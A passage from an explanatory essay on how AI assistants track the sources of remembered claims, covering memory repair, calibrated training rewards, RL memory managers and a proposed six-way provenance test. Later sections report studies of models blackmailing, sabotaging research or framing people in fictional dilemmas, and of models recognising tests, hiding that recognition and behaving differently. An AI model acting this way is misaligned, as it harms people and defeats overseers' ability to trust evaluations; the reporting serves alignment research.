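Suppose that a week after the meeting, Sam tells the assistant he was wrong. By then, it has written the note about the move, a staffing plan in which the Hartley account needs a new lead, and a list showing Priya's desk as free. It has also sent a laptop to Leeds. Deleting the note would leave the other mistakes in place. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in user profiles, where a claim can stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone.

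Computer scientists designed systems that recorded the support for each belief long before language models. *MemShift* (2026), a study of how to keep derived memories up to date, cites two early designs. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stored the justification for each belief and withdrew the belief when its justification failed. Johan de Kleer's version (1986) labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions sufficient to support it.

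De Kleer's labels list each set of sources that is enough on its own to support a conclusion. Suppose Jo has seen Priya's transfer letter. The move then has two separate supports, {Sam} and {Jo}, so it is still supported if Sam takes his remark back. The conclusion that Hartley needs a new lead also depends on the assistant's guess that Priya runs the account. Its supports are {Sam, guess} and {Jo, guess}, and it loses both if the guess is wrong. If Jo was only repeating Sam, the move has just one support, {Sam}, and both conclusions lose their support if he takes his remark back. A plain list of sources, "Sam, Jo, guess," would not distinguish these cases.

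*PACMI* applies the idea to agents' memories by giving each entry one of four states: active, needing verification, kept only as history, or superseded. If Sam made a correction, the note would be superseded, the claim about Hartley would need verification, and the decision about the desk would be kept only as history. An entry about Priya that did not depend on the move would stay active, even if its wording were similar. The system keeps the old text because a superseded entry still correctly answers questions such as why somebody gave away her desk in January.

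If Priya has the right to have a fact about her deleted, marking it as superseded isn't enough. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that the system then has to deal with the source, everything derived from it and any cached copies. It also warns that someone who asks a question during an update could get the corrected fact together with an old summary.

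*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by taking every affected item out of use before repairing any of them. The system finds these items by following links from the faulty source, rebuilds what the remaining sources support, and restores only the items that pass a check. The paper also tests six existing memory systems by deleting or correcting sources, or by changing the tools that the sources described. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. TierMem was among the worst, at 88% or more. Its summaries link to the log, which helps it find evidence, but it doesn't follow those links back from the log to withdraw a summary.

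Zhao and colleagues' system left no affected item in use when all the links were present, which follows from its design. The results with some links missing are more useful.

| Missing links | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A fact can't be traced past a missing link. The figures are close to what one would expect if each item lay at the end of a chain of 19 links. When 1% of all links are lost, the chance that such a chain is missing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. Software should record a link automatically whenever the assistant uses one entry to write another, because a model relied on to cite its sources will leave out far more than 1% of them.

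Withdrawal also removes useful material. After a correction, Zhao and colleagues' system restored 45.1% of the items it tried to repair in one set of tests and 33.1% in another. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% and 5.1%. Rebuilt summaries also need checking. *MemShift* notes that a language model may produce different results from the same inputs, unlike the software tools that inspired this approach.

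Changing the record cannot affect the laptop. In MemTX, withdrawing a belief also flags the actions that depended on it, so that someone can reverse the reversible ones and the system can log the rest as harm done. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot repair a derivation that nobody recorded. If a colleague copied "Leeds" from the directory into her own address book, nothing links the directory entry to her copy. The assistant can still tell her about the correction if the directory keeps a log of who looked up the entry.

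## Training and testing an assistant to track its sources

Software can store a quotation, apply a threshold and trace what depends on an entry, but it can't easily tell that Sam was joking or that a voice in the room came from a film. The model has to make those judgements, so developers need to train it to do so and then test whether it does. The usual ways of scoring models make this harder because they reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting doubt.

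### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn none, a guess can only help. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure. Of ten widely used benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

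Letting a model look things up doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guesses are still rewarded whenever the search fails. The same incentive applies when an assistant searches a transcript for the source of a claim and finds none.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

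p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1, or 9.

The same rule applies to the staff directory's threshold. When t is the writing threshold, L / (L + M), the penalty is L/M, which for the directory is also 9. Recording Priya's move on Sam's word alone, with a 51% chance of being correct, would have an expected score of −3.9. An independent report from Jo would raise that chance to 95% and the expected score to +0.5.

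The paper says that basing penalties on real harm is impractical for general benchmarks, since harm varies with the task and the user. It proposes stating the target in the instructions instead, so that one model can do well at every target. An assistant needs that flexibility because it might have to apply a threshold of 0.9 to an office directory and 0.1 to a list of allergies. Testers can check for it by asking the same questions with different targets. However, the paper does not test whether training with such targets works. Its scoring also covers only answering or declining, while an assistant can also ask someone or make a provisional note.

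### Rewards for honest confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state a reliable probability and let the software apply the threshold. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and changed the reward to

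R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

A model gets the highest total score on average by giving the likeliest answer and an honest probability that it is right. If that probability is p and is accurate, the average score is p². Giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score but a total of 0. Some other penalties for bad confidence would favor the deliberately wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer at 50% would score about −0.19 on average, which is worse than 0.

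The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required combining two paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked one of the needed paragraphs, and another third lacked both. The team also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
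| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar questions, ordinary training made the model's confidence less reliable. The new reward roughly halved the error, to 0.21, but that is still an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, which is far too large for a threshold of 0.9. Office talk would also be unfamiliar unless developers trained the model on it.

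The developers would also have to decide which answers count as correct. If the answer key contains whatever Sam said, the model learns how confident to be in the transcript, which is only the first of the four conditions for an entry to be true. To learn how often remarks like his turn out to be correct, it needs remarks paired with what happened later, such as personnel's records from three months afterward. Real examples are slow to collect and full of private conversation. Invented ones are easy to produce, but the developers choose how often the colleagues in them are wrong, so the model can't learn the real error rate from them.

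### Training the model to manage its memory

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to teach models what to store. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a "memory manager" in four steps:

1. A model extracts a piece of information from the conversation, and the system finds related entries in memory.
2. The manager adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or changes nothing.
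3. A second model, which stays fixed during this stage, uses the resulting memory to answer a question.
4. The manager earns 1 if the answer exactly matches the expected one, and 0 otherwise.

In the paper's example, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager treats the second adoption as a contradiction and deletes the record of Buddy, while the trained one records both dogs.

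The method needed only 152 questions with answers. On LoCoMo, the test of long conversations, a language model judged 62.7% of the trained system's answers correct, compared with 45.7% for the memory product Mem0 using the same underlying Llama model. But a version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices reached 58.8%. With a Qwen model, the two kinds of training scored almost the same, at 61.5% and 61.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the task by either method.

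The reward does not depend on who said something, and it may discourage hedges. Suppose a training question asks where Priya will work in April, and the expected answer is "Leeds". If the manager has stored "Priya is moving to Leeds", the second model answers "Leeds" and the manager gets a point. If it has stored "Sam thinks Priya may be moving to Leeds", the second model may answer "Possibly Leeds, according to Sam", which is not an exact match, so the manager gets nothing. The manager is also not penalized for storing something private, or for a false entry that no question covers. Yan and colleagues excluded LoCoMo's adversarial questions because they had no ground-truth answers, but those were the questions most likely to reward declining to answer.

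Later systems mostly change when the reward arrives, not what it measures. *Mem-α* (2025) scores the memory after a whole series of conversations, by how well it answers questions. *Fine-Mem* (2026) adds questions about each chunk of conversation, so the manager gets feedback sooner. This helps with working out which of many memory decisions caused a much later success or failure, which *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, calls a fundamental obstacle. If the manager records Priya's move in January and a laptop goes missing in April, a single score at the end of the year is little help in working out whether the January entry was responsible. Each *Fine-Mem* entry has an identifier, the content and the step at which it was updated, but no field for a speaker.

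*DeltaMem* (2026) comes closer to what an assistant needs. Four-fifths of its reward depends on how well the updated memory matches a target, and the rest on using the right format and finding the right existing entries. If developers included the speaker and any hedging in the target entries, the reward could teach a model to keep them.

The training tasks matter as much as the reward. In *AtomMem* (2026), the model created, updated and deleted more entries as training went on, but preventing it from deleting anything hardly affected its results. *AtomMem* attributes this to tasks in which facts accumulate and seldom conflict. A model trained on such tasks gets little practice in noticing that Sam has taken something back.

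A memory manager is also limited by the actions it is allowed to take. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) ran Memory-R1's design with GPT-4.1-mini as the manager, on 1,400 sessions with 40 invented users. Of 65,411 decisions, 89.3% were to change nothing and 7.8% were to add an entry. Many of the facts may already have been in memory or not worth keeping, so this isn't necessarily a fault. *Fortunate Recall* argues that the gaps remaining with this stronger model come from the available actions, not from the model's ability. The manager can't ask a question or make a provisional note, and both would be useful to an assistant. If it is 51% sure about Priya's move, it has to record the move or drop it. *Fortunate Recall* also suggests constraining a learned manager with hand-written rules. The rules could, for example, stop it from changing anyone's office without a notice from personnel, but let it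 judge whether Sam was joking.

### Training a model to cite its sources

Developers could also reward a model for citing the turn that supports each claim. But as Yu and colleagues point out, citation benchmarks check whether a model claims to have used its context, not whether it did. A reward based on such a check would have the same weakness, because a model could write down a guess and then look for a turn to cite. This does little harm if the turn supports the claim, but more if nothing in the transcript does and the model cites the nearest sentence about Priya.

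The training examples should therefore include claims with no source, for which the right answer is "inferred". They should also come in pairs, with the same conversation in both but Sam's line given to Jo in the second. The developer can then reward the model only if its citation changes too. A model that names Sam by default, or because he usually talks about postings, would fail. Invented transcripts work well for this because the developer already knows who said each line.

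Training an assistant to quote exactly is a sensible first step, since miscopying caused many of the source errors in Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair test. But most of the models they tested did badly after even a short delay, so training should also include questions about sources late in a session. Models can evidently learn a similar skill, since fine-tuning taught a model in Zhang, Hu and Sun's test to ignore most commands from bystanders. However, that model was tested on cases much like those in its training, and meetings will also include less familiar ones.

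### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Anthropic has studied whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values openly, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

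In a third set of examples, which worked better still, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this advice worked as well as some 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

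The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas resembling the test improved the test score but not the audit results, which is dangerous because it hides a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

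For source tracking, an equivalent example might have a user say, "I overheard that a colleague is leaving. Should I put it in the handover notes?" The assistant would explain who could confirm it, whom a mistake would mislead and whether the news is the user's to share. This approach is promising, but the evidence for it comes from a different kind of failure. Reasons can bear directly on a model's choice when it considers blackmail, because it has a goal that conflicts with its values. When a model drops "I think" from a summary, however, it may just be compressing text. Training on good reasons might make it willing to keep hedges without helping it notice them.

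Anthropic's own researchers have since doubted how far such training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about how AIs behave tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

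Other results are more encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

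Training can therefore carry over, but developers can't assume it will, so an assistant trained on office meetings also needs testing on family emails and clinic visits. In the last study, the agents could measure progress on each of the ten failures with existing public benchmarks, which source tracking lacks.

### One sentence, six ways

A useful test would keep the words the same and change only their source. Suppose the assistant's user works in personnel and maintains the staff directory. The test puts the sentence "Priya is moving to the Leeds office in March" into a transcript in six ways.

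| How the sentence comes up | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Told: the user says it to the assistant for the directory | Change the entry and name the user as the source |
| Overheard: Sam says it to Lee | Make a provisional note that names Sam, or ask the user |
| Film: a character in a television drama says it in the background | Record nothing about the real Priya |
| Supposed: Lee says "Suppose this happens" and adds the sentence, then asks who would take the Hartley account | Help with the planning if asked, and leave the directory alone |
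| Guessed: the assistant wrote it in an earlier summary, because Priya had asked about trains to Leeds | Ask, or make a provisional note that names the assistant itself as the source |
| Withdrawn: Sam says it and adds a minute later, "Actually, no, that fell through" | Leave Priya's office as it was, and undo any change made in between |

A program that searches the transcript for the sentence would fail the test, because it would find the sentence every time. The test should vary the names, the claim and the time between Sam's remark and his retraction, and some transcripts should omit speaker labels. Otherwise, a model might learn the pattern of the test cases without learning the distinction they are meant to test.

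It should also change what is at stake. In a clinic, the assistant might overhear a daughter tell her brother, "Mum is allergic to penicillin." If nobody can ask the patient straight away, the assistant should record a possible allergy in the chart, mark it as unconfirmed and name the daughter as the source. An assistant that had only learned to hold back would fail this case by leaving the allergy out.

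A second stage would test the stored record. The tester starts a new session without the transcript and asks where Priya works and where that information came from. If the assistant stored only "Priya, Leeds" in the first session, it cannot recover the source in the second, however good its judgement.

### Scoring the six-way test

The test needs five measures. Two count the basic mistakes, false entries and missed entries. The third counts the assistant's questions, which take up people's time. The fourth is how often the assistant names the right source for the claims it records, notes or asks about, and the fifth is how often it keeps a speaker's hedge.

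For example, ten sets of the six cases make 60 transcripts. Priya really is moving in 18 of them: all ten "told" cases, five of the overheard ones and three of those the assistant guessed. She is staying in the other 42. In half of the overheard cases, Sam begins with "I think". As in the earlier staff directory example, a false entry takes up 90 minutes, a missed one 10 and a question 3. A provisional note takes up 4 minutes if the claim is true and 2 if it is false.

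| | Never writes | Writes everything as fact | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| Missed entries | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Source named correctly | Nothing to score | 0 of 60 | 28 of 31 |
| Hedge kept | Nothing to score | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sets with the right action in all six cases | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total cost | 180 min | 3,780 min | 150 min |

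The selective assistant records the ten facts it was told, which takes no extra time. It makes provisional notes of the ten overheard claims (5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 30 minutes) and asks about its ten guesses (another 30 minutes). It ignores the film and the suppositions, but it misses one of Sam's retractions and changes the directory, which adds 90 minutes. It makes three mistakes about sources, each time attributing one of its own guesses to Sam.

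A test that counted only false entries would give the top rank to the assistant that never writes, although it failed to record even what its own user told it. Adding up the minutes corrects this, but only narrowly. If the selective assistant had missed a second retraction, its total would have risen to 240 minutes, which is worse than the total for never writing. An assistant that asked about all 60 sentences would also make no false or missed entries, and its total would be 180 minutes. Counting complete sets catches all these blanket policies, because none of them treats both the user's statement and the film correctly.

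Ten sets are enough for an illustration but not for a real test. An assistant that records film dialogue one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten film cases without a mistake.

Software can mark most of the answers, because the tester knows where each sentence came from. Deciding whether an entry has kept a hedge takes judgement, and such judgements vary. Reviewers of GovMem's candidates often disagreed, and the error rate for medical scribes changed greatly with the reviewer's instructions. Testers should therefore publish their marking instructions and have two people mark a sample independently.

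### The closest existing tests

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this problem.

| Test | The part it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and colleagues' word pairs | The model's own words and words it was given | Claims about the world, other speakers and a record |
| Zhang, Hu and Sun's voice commands | Speech from the user and from a bystander | Statements, and any decision about what to store |
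| Suzgun, Zou and colleagues' belief questions | What Mary believes and what is true | Storing either one and using it later |
| HaluMem | Unconfirmed details that came from the assistant | Remarks between other people |
| GroupMemBench | Conversations among several colleagues | A separate score for what the system stored |
| CIMemories | Whether a stored detail suits the setting | Whether the assistant should have stored it |
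| MEMOREPAIR | Removing whatever depended on a withdrawn source | Noticing in conversation that someone has withdrawn a claim |

None of the seven tests puts the same sentence into a film or a supposition and then checks what the assistant records. A developer could run them all and still not know whether the assistant would record something fictional or hypothetical as fact.

Fox and colleagues' study of medical scribes is closer to a complete test, because it compares a finished record with everything people said and includes planted traps and a retraction. But the doctor had asked the scribe to record the whole consultation, so the study could not test whether an assistant recognises information that nobody asked it to record.

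### Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

A good score is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' internal workings, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests but had detected when it was being tested.

Models don't always say when they think they are being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model had taken its situation for a test without saying so. The personal blog monkfrom.earth reports that Anthropic's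 research found signs of such awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench, a programming test, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. These figures are second-hand, but a gap of that size would mean that tests often measure how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, which is rare in real use.

Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

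A test can change a model's behaviour even when the model isn't hiding anything. In the study that Barlark reports, the evaluation setting alone led models to give too much weight to what users had stated outright, perhaps because tests usually reward that. In the six-way test, this might make an assistant record more than it would in a real meeting, though it might record less if it recognised that the test was about caution.

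The six-way test would be easy to recognise because a television drama is unlikely to mention the Leeds office. Testers can make it less obvious by hiding each sentence in an hour of ordinary talk and using claims that a drama could plausibly contain. In January 2026, Anthropic added similar measures to version 2.0 of Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make the scenarios more realistic.

A trial in a real office would be a stronger check. With the participants' agreement, the assistant would listen to their meetings and write to a copy of the directory that nobody else uses. Three months later, the developers would compare its entries with personnel's records. If the assistant had recorded 2% of overheard claims as fact in the constructed test but 10% in the office, they would know not to rely on the test score. But the trial can't replace the test, because three months of meetings may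 contain only a few retractions and no films.
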